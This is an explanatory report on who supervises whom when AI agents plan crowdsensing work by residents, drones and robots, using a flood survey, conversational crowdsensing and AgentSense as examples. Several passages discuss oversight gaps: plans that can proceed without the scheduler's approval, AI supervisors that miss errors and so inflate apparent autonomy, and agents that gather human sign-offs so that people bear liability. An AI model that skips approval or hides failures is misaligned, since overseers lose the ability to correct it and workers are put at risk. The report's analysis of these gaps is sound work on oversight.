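# Who supervises whom when AI agents coordinate people and robots

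## What supervision means when people, AI agents and robots share a job

AI agents have begun to plan work in the physical world. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write text. It has no body, so people, drones and ground robots do the physical parts of a job. Researchers have designed several such teams for crowdsensing, which means collecting data about places or events through many people, vehicles or robots that carry sensors. Supervising such a team is rarely one person's task. For example, the participant who assigns the work may have no say over the plan, and whoever must pay compensation if somebody gets hurt may never have seen it.

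### A flood survey in two hours

Suppose heavy rain has flooded several districts of a city, and the emergency office needs to know within two hours how deep the water is on the main roads. Its fixed instruments will probably not be enough. *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that water-level sensors are costly to calibrate, stand far apart and tend to fail in extreme events. Fuad (2026), in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, points out that no operational system reports street-level depth in real time at the centimetre resolution that route planning needs.

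The office types its request to an AI agent, with a deadline and a budget. The agent divides the roads into short stretches and matches each stretch to a kind of sensor. Drones fly over the districts to find where water has collected, and ground robots drive the streets that are still passable. Where the job needs a closer look, residents get a message asking for a photograph of a particular street sign. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cooperative Air–Ground–Human Crowdsensing in Emergency Rescue*, split up emergency surveys in much the same way. They assigned high-altitude sensing to drones, fast ground sensing to ground vehicles and detailed sensing to people, and they judged a plan by the share of tasks the team finished before time ran out.

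The next step is to estimate flood depths from the photographs. Alizadeh, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Urban Flood Mapping Using Traffic Signs for Route Optimization*, paired each photograph of a submerged stop sign with one of the same sign before the flood, then used a neural network and image processing to estimate the depth from each pair. They turned these estimates into a flood map and used a search algorithm to look for a dry route.

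In some places, residents already do their part of this job without an agent. *Collaborating with communities* (2021) describes 11 people in Indonesia and 15 in Fiji who photographed the water whenever it reached a marked line near their homes. They were volunteers, and the project paid only for their internet access. A researcher downloaded the pictures, assessed the water levels and entered them in a spreadsheet. In the two-hour survey, software would do the researcher's desk work and also tell people where to go and when.

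In the same example, the emergency office is the *requester*, the person or organisation that wants the job done and sets its goal and budget. The agent is the *planner*, which splits the job into tasks and assigns them. An ordinary optimisation program with no language model can also be a planner. A resident who carries out a task, paid or unpaid, is a *worker*, and a machine that does so, including a drone, is a robot. The *operator* watches robots or agents at work and can correct or stop them, as a drone pilot at a screen does. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts the agent to use and gives it money, access or authority. The emergency office might deploy the agent itself or hire a contractor to do so, and this choice matters a good deal when something goes wrong.

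### How an agent reaches the physical world

A language model produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs. Conventional software then executes the request. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected language models to drones this way in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. Their server offers a model 98 tools, including taking off, flying to a location and landing. When the model requests one, its host program passes the call to the server, which checks it against safety rules and the boundaries of the permitted flight zone. A command goes to the autopilot only if the call passes every check. The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable even if the model disconnects. In 110 simulated trials of flight zone violations, no aircraft left the zone.

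The designers treat the model as an untrusted commander, apparently because its orders can crash the drone. Without an explicit "wait" function, the model will order a take-off and then immediately a flight to the destination, and the drone flies into the ground before it has gained height. The designers added the function to prevent this.

Ground robots can work through a similar interface. *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026) presents software that converts a robot's map, position and camera images into descriptions a language model can interpret. Both systems use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) calls city agents of this type "semi-embodied" because they act through databases, platforms and other programs' interfaces.

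An agent reaches people through messages, calls and payments. Luna, an AI agent that manages the San Francisco shop Andon Market, found painters on Yelp, sent an enquiry, gave instructions over the phone and paid them when they had finished, according to blooloop. In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Umang Bhatt, a Cambridge researcher on trustworthy AI, calls this arrangement a "Human API", a menu of requests that software can make to a person much as it would call another program. The comparison describes the software well but leaves out a practical difference. The drone server vets every command before the aircraft moves, whereas a text message that sends a resident towards a swollen river is not vetted unless the deployer has built a filter, so the only safety check left may be the resident's own judgement.

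### Five powers

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The three Google DeepMind researchers consider delegation from an AI agent to a human just as relevant as the more familiar delegation from a human to an agent. When an agent delegates to a human, the transfer is bound to be uneven. For example, an agent can have the authority to send a resident to a flooded street, but it has no money of its own to compensate the resident for an injury.

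It therefore helps to break supervision into five powers. *Assigning* work means choosing who does which task and when. *Approving* a plan means accepting, changing or rejecting it before anyone acts on it. *Watching* means following the work as it happens, and *stopping* means halting a task, a machine or the agent. *Answering* for the work means owing an explanation, and perhaps compensation, when it goes wrong.

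Suppose that a contractor runs the flood agent for the city and employs a drone pilot. The powers might then fall as follows.

| Participant | Assign | Approve | Watch | Stop | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency office (requester) | No | Yes | The map of results | The whole job | To the public |
| AI agent (planner) | Yes | No | All tasks | Single tasks | No |
| Resident (worker) | No | Own task, by refusing | No | Own task, by leaving | For own conduct |
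| Drone pilot (operator) | No | No | The drones | The drones | For safe flight |
| Contractor (deployer) | No | No | The agent's logs | The agent | To the city |

Many of these entries would change under another contract, and the last column also depends on local law. Under this one, the contractor can shut the agent down at any time but sees only the agent's logs, so it may not learn that a task has put someone in danger until that person complains. The resident is closest to the water but has no power over anyone else's part of the plan.

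Andon Market shows a similar split in a working business. Luna, an AI agent, hired two full-time workers for the shop, but their formal employer is Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, which guarantees their pay and legal protection, according to Fortune (2026). The workers take instructions from Luna, which Andon Labs can switch off. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes the company's operations as having zero human "decision-makers". The company still chose to run the experiment and remains the employer, though his description may be fair as an account of who assigns the daily work.

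Field trials of HAC-ER, a British disaster-response prototype, offer some evidence of how much it matters whether people can approve a plan or only watch it. *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes four trials, run as a game on a university campus with 40 participants in all, most of them students. In each trial, eight players acted as emergency responders while a simulated radioactive cloud spread, and two more sat at headquarters. In the first version of the system, the planner sent tasks straight to the responders. Headquarters could follow events on a map, but could change an assignment only by writing a text message on a channel that everyone shared. In the second version, headquarters confirmed or edited each assignment before it went out.

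Responders accepted 24 of 51 assignments in the first version and 30 of 39 in the second. Completed assignments rose from 21 of 51 to 28 of 39. Approval does not explain all of this improvement. The second version also had a planner that allowed for refusals, and it showed tasks on a map, where the first had sent only text. The 39 assignments were those headquarters had approved, so it had presumably already removed some of the weaker proposals. Two trials of each version is also a small sample. Perhaps more telling, the researchers observed that headquarters players in the first version struggled to intervene at all. They could see what the planner was doing but had hardly any means of changing it.

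The responders could reject a task, but anyone who pressed "reject" first saw a reminder of the deadline and had to confirm the choice.

A system can also separate monitoring from command. The drone server of Ramos Silva and Burke can let a program follow a mission without letting it control the drone. The server also has fixed rules that work without a model or person. They turn a drone back when its battery falls to 25% or it leaves the permitted zone, and land it when the battery falls to 10%. The designers had good reason not to leave monitoring to a language model, since six of nine scored trials failed when a model supervised a 37.8-minute simulated survey that a simple script had completed. Human supervisors also have limits. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "span of control" from the study of organisations to ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive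 fatigue or too many errors.

Answering for the work is the easiest of the five parts of supervision to separate from the others. HAC-ER recorded which person or program had produced each piece of information and what it was based on, so that an investigator could trace a bad decision to its origin. Such a record identifies who acted, but not who should be held responsible. Bhatt worries that agents will collect human confirmations to protect their developers. If a hiring agent ranks the candidates and a manager clicks "yes" to the top one, the manager then faces any discrimination claim. The manager formally approved the choice, but whether they had real power over it depends on how much they could see and whether they had time to look.

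### From phones to mixed teams

Crowdsensing began with people and their phones. Ganti, Ye and Lei (2011) named the field in *Mobile crowdsensing* and defined it as individuals with sensing and computing devices collectively sharing data to measure and map phenomena of common interest. For example, drivers using the navigation service Waze report accidents and traffic jams for a shared map. *Crowdsensing 2.0* describes another application, Third-Eye, which estimates fine-particle pollution from outdoor photographs taken on citizens' phones. In applications like these, software did little supervising. People reported what they came across, and the program combined their reports. But phones go where their owners go, which leaves parts of a city thinly covered, so researchers turned to methods that allocate sensing tasks across a city within a budget. *AgentSense* (2025) reviews some of these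 methods.

Drones, vehicles and fixed sensors joined the human crowd because people cannot reach some places. HAC-ER already combined public reports, drones and human responders in 2016, and its designers described arrangements with "humans as workers and agent as task master". Optimisation software did the planning in these teams. Lu and colleagues' planner, which learned by trial and error in simulation, completed on average 18.42% more tasks than the methods they compared it with. In their model, a drone has a location, a range and a battery, and a ground vehicle must stop its own sensing to replace the battery of a stranded drone. A human worker has only a location and a range, so the model does not allow for a person who is tired or unwilling. The HAC-ER team, by contrast, had added refusals to its planner after responders in early trials ignored instructions.

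Language models changed what the planner could do and how people dealt with it. In Zhu, Zhao and colleagues' *Conversational Crowdsensing* (2024), a requester describes a need in ordinary language, and AI agents design the tasks, draw up the plan and direct both people and robots. The paper presents a design and proposes applications, but does not report a system in use. Later work supplied parts of such a system. *AgentSense* uses agents to revise a city's sensing plan as conditions change. The planner in *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) can give a task to a human when no robot can do it. By 2026 agents were also recruiting people. Fortune reports that the lead agent for a café run by Andon Labs advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held telephone interviews and made the offers. The start-up RentAHuman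 lets agents book people for single errands.

The role of people in these designs has changed. Zhu and colleagues expect a workforce that is about 80% digital, 15% robotic and 5% human. Most work would run automatically, with people joining remotely when something goes wrong and experts going to the scene if that fails. Bhatt calls this kind of position "on call" rather than "in the loop". He argues that a doctor exercises authority when signing off a treatment plan, but serves as a thermometer when an agent prompts them to check for a fever. In another of his examples, a climate-risk agent asks a resident near a bridge to photograph the water upstream.

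## Conversational crowdsensing, a design that gives each participant a role

Zhu and colleagues give every person and agent in a crowdsensing job a role and list the steps each agent takes, so their design shows fairly precisely who would hold each of the five powers. They call it conversational because people and agents coordinate through messages in ordinary language. The design grew out of workshops that Fei-Yue Wang and Bin Chen, two of Zhu's co-authors, had started on *crowdsensing intelligence*, their term for sensing by people, software and robots that largely organise themselves. *Crowd Sensing Intelligence for ITS* (2023), a letter on the second workshop, sorted the participants into biological, digital and robotic, meaning people, AI agents and robots.

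The next workshop dealt with *autonomous crowdsensing*, in which agents take over most of the organising. In *Autonomous Crowdsensing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) complain that people in traditional projects design, assign and carry out the tasks and evaluate the results. This makes projects slow to respond and excludes volunteers who lack the skills. A project also stops if the central institution running it fails. Wu and colleagues would give most of the steps to language models and leave people mainly the unexpected or complex problems.

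Wu and colleagues would also replace the central institution with a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members vote on decisions. Its rules run as programs on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Agents would direct the robots, assist the people and cross-check what other agents produce. Wu and colleagues concede that language models have biases, that attackers might extract private data, and that people may still have to do many tasks where sensing devices are missing. Conversational crowdsensing, a more detailed version of the same idea, followed within months.

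### People, agents and robots

The human community has four roles. A *requester* states a need, and a human *scheduler* supplies the goals and the budget. In the flood survey, the emergency office would fill both roles. "Amateurish" workers need no training, only the human ability to recognise things, reason and handle a device. An agent guides them through the task. "Proficient" workers are specialists who deal with problems that agents cannot solve. One person can hold several of these roles.

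The AI community has eight. The term "AI worker" always refers to an agent, not a person. A microtask is a job small enough for one worker, with a title and instructions.

| Agent | Receives | Does | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI designer | The requester's need | Drafts and revises microtasks | Drafts to AI workers, then the design to the requester |
| AI worker | Microtasks | Carries them out, in simulation or for real | Results to AI critics or managers |
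| AI critic | Results of trials | Judges them and discusses them with other critics | A report to the designer or strategist |
| AI strategist | Goals, budget and microtask design | Chooses microtasks and matches them to workers | Drafts to AI workers, then the plan to the scheduler |
| AI manager | Design and plan | Distributes microtasks and checks the quality of results | Microtasks to AI workers and assistants, results to the reporter |
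| AI assistant | Microtasks meant for people | Writes instructions, then guides and monitors the person step by step | Results to the manager |
| AI supervisor | The behaviour of AI workers | Looks for problems and discusses solutions with a person | Guidance to AI workers |
| AI reporter | Results of microtasks | Combines and summarises them | Reports to the requester and the manager |

Robots form the third community, and Zhu and colleagues pair each one with an AI worker that tells it what to do. They do this because drones and ground vehicles from different makers have different interfaces and settings, and the AI workers let other agents address them all in the same way. When two robots cooperate, their AI workers exchange the messages. A robot in difficulty asks a specialist for help through its AI worker, or the specialist takes over the controls remotely. Others have since built similar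 pairings, including *HMCF* (2025), in which each robot's agent also checks whether the robot can do its task.

With this pairing, the specialists supervising the robot learn about its problems from a language model's description unless they take over the robot themselves. A poor description could lead them to choose the wrong remedy.

### Who talks to whom

Conversation takes place between people, between people and agents, and between agents. Agents talk among themselves to design tasks, make plans and assign work without waiting for anyone. They talk to people to find out what they want, guide workers and ask for help.

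Conversation between people is the more unusual part of the design. Traditional crowdsensing usually kept workers apart to protect their privacy and to stop them influencing one another's data. Zhu and colleagues want workers to be able to ask a requester directly what a difficult task means, because automated design and planning can distort the original request. They also have a political reason. Crowd workers do a lot of unseen, unpaid work, which Zhu and colleagues attribute largely to having no place where workers and requesters can discuss tasks and rules as equals. They argue that such a place could help workers form unions and protect them from manipulation by AI.

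This is a real argument for the design, but it depends on how the deployer sets up the conversations. Zhu and colleagues also describe a layout in which workers complete their tasks independently, which prevents bias and cheating. A deployer that chose this layout would presumably remove the channel workers might use to organise, but the AI assistant would still monitor each of them.

### From a request to a plan

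In the requesting phase, the emergency office tells the AI designer that it needs water depths on the main roads. The designer drafts several versions of a microtask, such as photographing a street sign. AI workers then attempt each version in a virtual scenario. They can have different knowledge and abilities to imitate a varied crowd, so a worker without local knowledge might choose the wrong sign. The AI critics compare the attempts in a group chat. One might check whether the task yields valid data, and another whether the instructions are usable. The designer revises the task and repeats the trial, then shows the result to the emergency office, which can ask for further changes.

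The scheduling phase works in much the same way. Using the goals and budget, the AI strategist formulates an optimisation problem of assigning microtasks to workers based on their ability, cost and reputation. Such problems are typically NP-hard, meaning no known method finds the best answer quickly in every large case, so the strategist uses search software to find a good one. AI workers carry out the plan in simulation and critics assess it. The strategist then improves the plan and sends it to the scheduler.

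Simulation comes first partly because human designers know too little about the people who will do the tasks. It can also expose a confusing instruction before anyone leaves home. But the simulated crowd consists of language models, which, as the paper acknowledges, can produce false or even harmful output. Existing crowdsensing datasets are static and rarely contain everything a trial needs, so Zhu and colleagues propose to generate much of the data from artificial models of the real system. The simulation will also miss hazards that nobody has put into the scenario, such as a kerb hidden by floodwater.

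### Three modes for carrying out the plan

The executing phase begins when the AI manager distributes the microtasks. It normally runs in *autonomous mode*. AI workers do desk work, such as labelling images and collecting information online, and direct the robots that work outside. The AI supervisor monitors the AI workers, while the AI reporter compiles results as they arrive.

Suppose a ground robot stops at a flooded underpass. If the AI supervisor recognises this as a problem, the system switches to *parallel mode*. The supervisor contacts a specialist, who can be anywhere, then explains the problem and proposes solutions. After the two discuss them, the supervisor passes the chosen solution to the robot's AI worker.

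If the robot is still stuck after that, *emergency mode* begins. Zhu and colleagues describe this mode in two ways. In their disaster example, experts or an emergency team go to the site. In their general description of the executing phase, AI assistants guide human workers through the task with personalised instructions, so that even people without specialised knowledge can complete it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe sending experts in *Parallel intelligence in three decades*, a review of the theory behind the design.

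In a flood, the first of these two accounts puts a trained team at the underpass, while the second might put the nearest resident there with a phone. The second also implies that residents mostly receive tasks after both the agents and a remote specialist have failed, when the work is likely to be hardest.

In the disaster example, the job returns to parallel mode once someone has solved the problem. A person then monitors it remotely for a set period before it becomes autonomous again.

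The conditions for moving between modes are loosely defined. Wang and colleagues start parallel mode when something "undefined or undesired" occurs, and Zhu and colleagues start it when the supervisor finds a problem. Neither team sets a time after which a problem counts as unsolved. The lack of a limit may not matter much for a stranded robot, but a worker in rising water would want to know how long the agent and the specialist can spend discussing the problem.

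### A workforce that is 5% human

Zhu and colleagues' design calls for 80% digital, 15% robotic and 5% human participants. These percentages do not come from a count of participants in a working system.

The paper also gives a separate but similar set of percentages for its disaster example. Autonomous mode would handle over 80% of cases, parallel mode under 15% and emergency mode under 5%. So people would make up 5% of the workforce but could have to deal with almost 20% of the cases. In a team of 1,000 participants that handled 1,000 cases, 50 people might face nearly 200 cases, or about four each.

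One operator could probably manage four cases spread over a day, but floods tend to cause many failures at once. If a mobile network fails, every robot in the district may need help in the same ten minutes, and one operator can only watch so much. The argument for saving human labour is strongest when problems are rare and unrelated, and in a disaster survey they may be neither.

### Where the five powers fall

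The steps in the design imply the following division.

| Power | Requesting | Scheduling | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | AI designer defines the tasks | AI strategist matches tasks to workers | AI manager distributes them |
| Approve | Requester | Scheduler, by implication | Specialist, if consulted |
| Watch | AI critics, in simulation | AI critics, in simulation | AI supervisor watches AI workers; AI assistant watches people |
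| Stop | Requester, by implication | Scheduler, by implication | Specialist, for a robot under remote control |
| Answer | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Agents do all the assigning and, during execution, most of the monitoring. The requester's power to approve is fairly clear, since the designer must find out whether the requester wants improvements. The scheduler's power is less clear, because the strategist's last listed step is to send the scheduler the plan, and the list doesn't include waiting for an answer. A programmer who followed the list exactly could build a system that sends the plan and proceeds without the scheduler's approval.

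Wang and colleagues' review gives people more authority, placing human workers in "top authority" over the whole system. In its hospital version, doctors can change the decisions of digital doctors and interrupt robots. Conversational crowdsensing comes from the same school of thought and may well be intended to include the same right. However, the description of its executing phase doesn't include a way for a requester to halt a campaign.

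Zhu and colleagues would store the agents' messages on a blockchain, which should help an investigator find out which agent sent a worker where. Wu and colleagues see it as an advantage that a decentralised system needs no third-party platform, but an injured worker would then have no platform company to complain to.

### When the supervisor misses a problem

People mostly join the executing phase when the AI supervisor calls them. Their authority therefore depends on its judgement, and they may never learn of a problem it does not recognise.

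Suppose a drone photographs a half-submerged stop sign. An AI worker compares the picture with an old photograph of the wrong sign and reports 20 centimetres of water when there are 60. The worker completed its task and returned a number in the right format, so the supervisor sees nothing odd and has no reason to call anyone. The AI manager's quality check might catch the error if the water in neighbouring streets is much deeper. Otherwise the reporter includes the figure in its summary, and the emergency office may send an ambulance down that road.

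The design has other ways to detect problems. A robot can ask for help through its AI worker, but only if one of them registers a difficulty. In the paper's mining example, human operators notice abnormal conditions and tell the agents. This works where people are present, but a team that is 5% human will leave many streets without a human team member.

Missed problems also make the system look better than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks go wrong and there are no false alarms. A supervisor that catches 90 of the problems leaves 910 tasks in autonomous mode, while one that catches only 50 leaves 950. The weaker supervisor makes the system look more autonomous, so reaching the proposed 80% would not show that the work was sound. To find out, a deployer would have to check some of the tasks that nobody had flagged.

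*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) presents software for office procedures with a mode that uses a fixed rule, instead of a supervisor's judgement, to decide when to involve a person. A language model interprets the request once, and conventional code then follows a set procedure. If another program fails to respond or an input is missing, the code stops immediately and passes the work to a human operator. A more flexible mode lets a language model attempt a recovery first, which is closer to what an AI supervisor does. The advantage of the strict rule is that no agent decides whether an error deserves a person's attention. However, it would still miss the wrong stop sign, because the program would have run without an error. It would also stop a flood survey every time a drone lost its signal, which is the kind of interruption Zhu and colleagues want to spare people.

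The conversational crowdsensing paper acknowledges the danger in general terms. It calls an appropriate level of human supervision "exceedingly significant" and warns of a growing risk as people come to rely on AI decisions. It therefore asks researchers to pay more attention to "AI-in-the-loop" work, in which a person runs the job and consults an agent when necessary. That person would not have to wait for an agent to notice something, but people would take back much of the workload that the design is meant to remove. The design's three operating modes instead put agents in charge and keep people on call.

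### What researchers have built since 2024

The wider theory has a longer practical record than the conversational design. Wang and colleagues' review lists traffic signal control in the Chinese city of Taicang, public transport management during the 2010 Asian Games in Guangzhou, and the Baorixile open-pit mine, where it reports less human involvement and lower safety risks. These projects tested decisions on an artificial copy of a real system before applying them. They lend some support to testing plans in simulation but are much weaker evidence for a supervisor built on a language model, and the Guangzhou project came more than a decade before ChatGPT.

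Several of the people behind conversational crowdsensing later built a smaller system with a similar division of labour, described in *CityEQA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025). A simulated drone answers questions about a detailed 3D model of a real city, for instance about a car on the west side of a particular building. A planner divides each question into steps, a manager keeps a map and tracks progress, and specialised "actors" move the drone, search the area and collect the information.

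This agent averaged 3.00 on 200 tasks, with another language model grading its answers from 1 to 5. People who explored the same scenes averaged 4.94, so the agent achieved 60.7% of the human score. That percentage somewhat overstates the agent's performance, because even a useless answer earns 1 point and a language model that saw no pictures averaged 2.34. If that 1 point is subtracted from both the agent's and the human average, the agent's score is about half the human score. The agent ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and a current model would probably do better.

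When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o an image taken from the right place, it averaged 4.37. The agent evidently lost more points getting a good picture than interpreting it. An agent that looks at the wrong car can still return a confident answer about it, much like the AI worker with the wrong stop sign. The experiment had no AI supervisor to catch such answers and no human workers.

Other teams have worked on planning, as in *AgentSense*, and on linking agents to machines. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), users state a mission in plain language and an agent carries it out with a swarm of drones. The study found that dependable behaviour required a standard description of each device, which supports the reasoning behind Zhu and colleagues' uniform AI workers.

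*MultiUAV-Plat* (2026) provides a simulator for agents that plan for several drones. It tests them with hidden validators, so researchers need not rely on a language-model critic to judge the plans. People can also watch a simulated mission live and intervene by hand. Researchers could measure the weakest point of the 2024 design by planting faults in such missions and counting how many an AI supervisor reports.

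## How a planner assigns sensing tasks to people, vehicles and drones

The AI strategist's search software matches tasks with workers by maximising a number. In crowdsensing, that number often measures coverage, meaning how much data the participants will collect and how evenly it will be spread across the city and the day. The choice of measure largely determines who has to go where.

### The coverage formula

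One measure that later planners adopted comes from Ji, Zheng and Li (2016), in *Urban Sensing Based on Human Mobility*. They had data from a noise survey in Beijing in which 34 students chose for themselves when and where to measure. The survey produced 3,313 readings for 8,000 yuan, but the readings piled up around the students' colleges and were scarce elsewhere. Ji and colleagues therefore wrote a planner that gives each person a route, and they scored its plans with a formula that *AgentSense* also uses:

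J(D) = αE(D) + (1 − α) log₂ Q(D)

D is the data a plan should produce, Q(D) is the number of readings, and E(D) is their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread across places. If p is the share of readings from a given place, E(D) is the sum of −p log₂ p over all places. It is zero when every reading comes from one place and highest when all places have the same number. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much evenness matters compared with quantity. Because the second term is logarithmic, going from four readings to eight adds as much to it as going from 400 to 800.

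Evenness also depends on how finely the map divides the city. If four readings fill the 2 × 2 block of squares in one corner of a 4 × 4 grid, no square has more than one, so they look as even as four readings spread across the four corners. But when the grid is divided into quarters, all four clustered readings fall into the same quarter. Ji and colleagues compute the entropy at several scales of space and time, weight each scale so that it has the same maximum, and average the results. The clustered readings then score 1 and the scattered ones 3.

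The planner chooses participants and gives each a task to maximize J while keeping total pay within the budget. Each route must also fit the participant's schedule. In Ji and colleagues' scheme, people report their start point, destination, departure time and arrival deadline. They earn an hourly rate for their slack time, which is the time between departure and deadline that the direct trip would not use.

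### Why planners settle for a good plan

There are about a million possible groups to recruit from 20 candidates, and more than a billion billion from 60. Each person could also visit the places within reach in different orders, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of places.

The value of each person's route depends on all the others, because a second reading in a street adds less than the first. A planner therefore can't score people one at a time. This recruitment problem is NP-hard, so practical planners produce good plans that may not be optimal.

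Ji and colleagues use two shortcuts to plan each person's route. Their program first lists the places and times the person could reach and calculates how much coverage each would add on its own. It then uses dynamic programming to build the best route to each point from the best routes to earlier points. The result is approximate because the coverage values of two stops on the same route don't simply add up.

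To choose the group, the program recruits people at random until the budget runs out. It then tries replacing one person with another, keeps the change only if coverage improves, and stops after about 100 failed attempts in a row. The search took 8 minutes with 244 candidate journeys. A method that tested every remaining candidate at each step took 55 minutes and achieved lower coverage.

### A flood survey with seven readings

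This example uses the two-hour flood survey again, with α = 0.5 and entropy measured at a single scale, that of four districts. One plan collects eight readings: five near the station, where many residents are at home, and one each in the market, harbour and hillside districts. Its entropy is 1.55 and log₂ 8 is 3, so J is about 2.27. A second plan collects seven readings, split 2, 2, 2 and 1 across the districts. Its entropy is 1.95 and log₂ 7 is 2.81, so J is about 2.38. The second plan scores higher because its readings are spread more evenly. If the emergency office had set α below about 0.32, the first plan would have scored higher and more people would have stayed near the station.

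In the winning plan, a drone takes both harbour readings, a ground robot takes both market readings and residents take the other three. Then the wind rises, the drone can't fly, and the score drops to 1.92.

Suppose the budget has room for one more photograph by a resident. It would be most useful at the harbour, so the planner messages someone who lives nearby. That resident refuses because the water in the street is moving fast. The planner then sends the robot to the harbour for one of its two readings and asks a resident at the market to fill the gap this leaves.

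| Plan | Station | Market | Harbour | Hillside | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most readings near the station | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.27 |
| More even plan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.38 |
| Drone grounded | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.92 |
| Resident sent to the harbour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Robot sent to the harbour, resident to the market | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |

The last two plans have the same score because the formula counts readings regardless of who takes them. If the robot's detour costs more than the resident's photograph, a planner that also accounts for the budget will pick the resident. If that resident refuses, nothing in the score or the budget makes the planner try the robot before asking the next resident on the same street.

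Planners have ways to cope when participants drop out. Ji and colleagues recruit a second round of people with whatever money is left. *ContinuousSensing* (2024), a system for mixed teams of people and robots, transfers unfinished tasks from participants who have failed to others who are available. This keeps the data coming, but the planner also needs to record why the first participant gave up, or it may send the next one into the same fast-moving water.

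### AgentSense: language models around a conventional planner

In the example, the planner received the wind and the refusal as data it could use directly. In practice, they would probably arrive as a weather bulletin and a text message. *AgentSense* uses language models to turn such messages into changes to the plan.

A conventional planner first produces a complete plan that respects the budget and everyone's timetable. By default, the planner is a greedy program that repeatedly adds the task that increases coverage the most. When something changes, a language model called the *disturbance parser* turns the message reporting it into a record with a type, a description and a value, such as a blocked area and its position on the grid.

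A *solver* agent then edits the plan in small steps, for example by adding a worker or changing a route. It uses a tool to check that every worker can still get from start to destination in time. An *evaluator* agent uses other tools to compute coverage and cost, compares heat maps of the old and new plans, and writes a ranked list of suggestions. One sample suggestion is to replace worker 2 with worker 5 to save money without losing coverage.

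Finally, a *memory* agent compares the plans, picks the edit that seems to have mattered most and stores it for later rounds. Saving single edits worked better than saving whole plans. The system did worse with whole plans than with no memory, perhaps because long lists of coordinates are hard for a language model to interpret.

The researchers tested the system on the movements of Beijing taxis in 2008 and of ride-hailing drivers in South-East Asia, with 20 trials per setting. A trial succeeded if the agents made a valid improvement to the first plan within ten rounds. In the largest Beijing setting, with 60 workers and 1,024 grid squares, AgentSense succeeded in 95% of trials and GPT-4.1 alone in 30%. GPT-4.1 often failed by exceeding the budget. Newer models have superseded all those in the comparison, so the 30% is weak evidence of what a single current model could do.

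The bar for success was also low. The average gain in that setting was about 1%, and gains were smaller when the first plan was better. Starting from Ji and colleagues' planner, the strongest of the six tested, the agents raised the score from 5.701 to 5.708. This took about 827,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

At all three sizes of the Beijing task, Ji and colleagues' 2016 planner scored higher on its own than AgentSense did after refining any of the five weaker plans. If coverage is a city's only goal and nothing unexpected happens, the 2016 planner is the better choice.

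The case for agents is stronger when conditions change. AgentSense was tested on seven disturbances, including blocked areas, absent workers and new budgets, and found a workable plan in 90% to 100% of trials. Losing workers lowered the coverage score by about 1%, while bad weather, which slowed everyone down, lowered it by 44% in the largest setting. But no other planner was tested on these disturbances. The older planner might have done just as well if a clerk had marked the blocked area on the map and restarted it. If so, the useful part of AgentSense would be the parser, which could do the clerk's job.

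Other designs use a language model mainly as an interface. In *Towards Efficient Low Altitude Sensing* (2026), a language model turns a plain-language request into a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and a separately trained program assigns the drones. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of drone scheduling, also describes the language model as an interface that does not replace the optimisation model.

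AgentSense also uses language models to explain the plan. Ten experts in urban sensing rated its explanations from 0 to 5 for clarity, relevance, consistency, usefulness and detail, and it scored highest on nearly every criterion. They found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 wrote fluently but sometimes neglected the constraints. We can't tell from these ratings whether a reviewer would catch a bad plan that came with a good explanation. Only experts took part, so we also can't tell what workers would think of the explanations.

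### When every drone needs a pilot

Maximising coverage suits a noise map, where a reading from one street can partly substitute for one from the next. After an earthquake, rescuers may instead need to see specific places. *Collaborative Scheduling of Time-dependent UAVs, Vehicles and Workers for Crowdsensing* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore maximises only the number of completed tasks.

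Their planner, HoCs-MPQ, schedules drones, electric vehicles and workers who become available and leave at different times. The workers are drone pilots. Han and colleagues do not expect drones to find their own way through ruins, so a task counts as complete only after a drone and a worker have met at the task location. Drivers charge the drones from the vehicles at safe, open places. The planner therefore has to match drones, workers, vehicles, task locations and charging points together.

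Every few minutes, the planner lists the possible moves, such as sending a particular drone and worker to a task. A move has a base weight of 100 if it completes a task, 10 if it recharges a drone, and 0 if it only involves travelling or waiting. The planner divides this weight by the travel time and adds a smaller amount for ending up in a useful position. Two moves conflict if they need the same participant.

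The planner then searches for the set of moves with no conflicts and the highest total weight, called a maximum weight independent set. Since the scheduling problem is NP-hard, the planner starts with a greedy choice, then alters it to search for a better one. It considers the heaviest moves first to save time.

HoCs-MPQ completed an average of 49% of tasks in two hours, 84% in three and 93% in four across four sets of real and simulated data. It improved on the closest of the four main methods it was compared with, a planner trained by trial and error in simulation, by an average of 12.89%. At that average completion rate, an office that needs its flood survey in two hours would have about half the tasks unfinished.

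Decisions took less than a second on these datasets. But when Han and colleagues quadrupled the number of tasks, the area and the team (from 100 participants to 400), a single decision took 673 seconds, or more than 11 minutes. The main tests called for a new decision every 5 to 15 minutes. This planner may therefore be too slow for a city-wide disaster, where a planner would be most useful.

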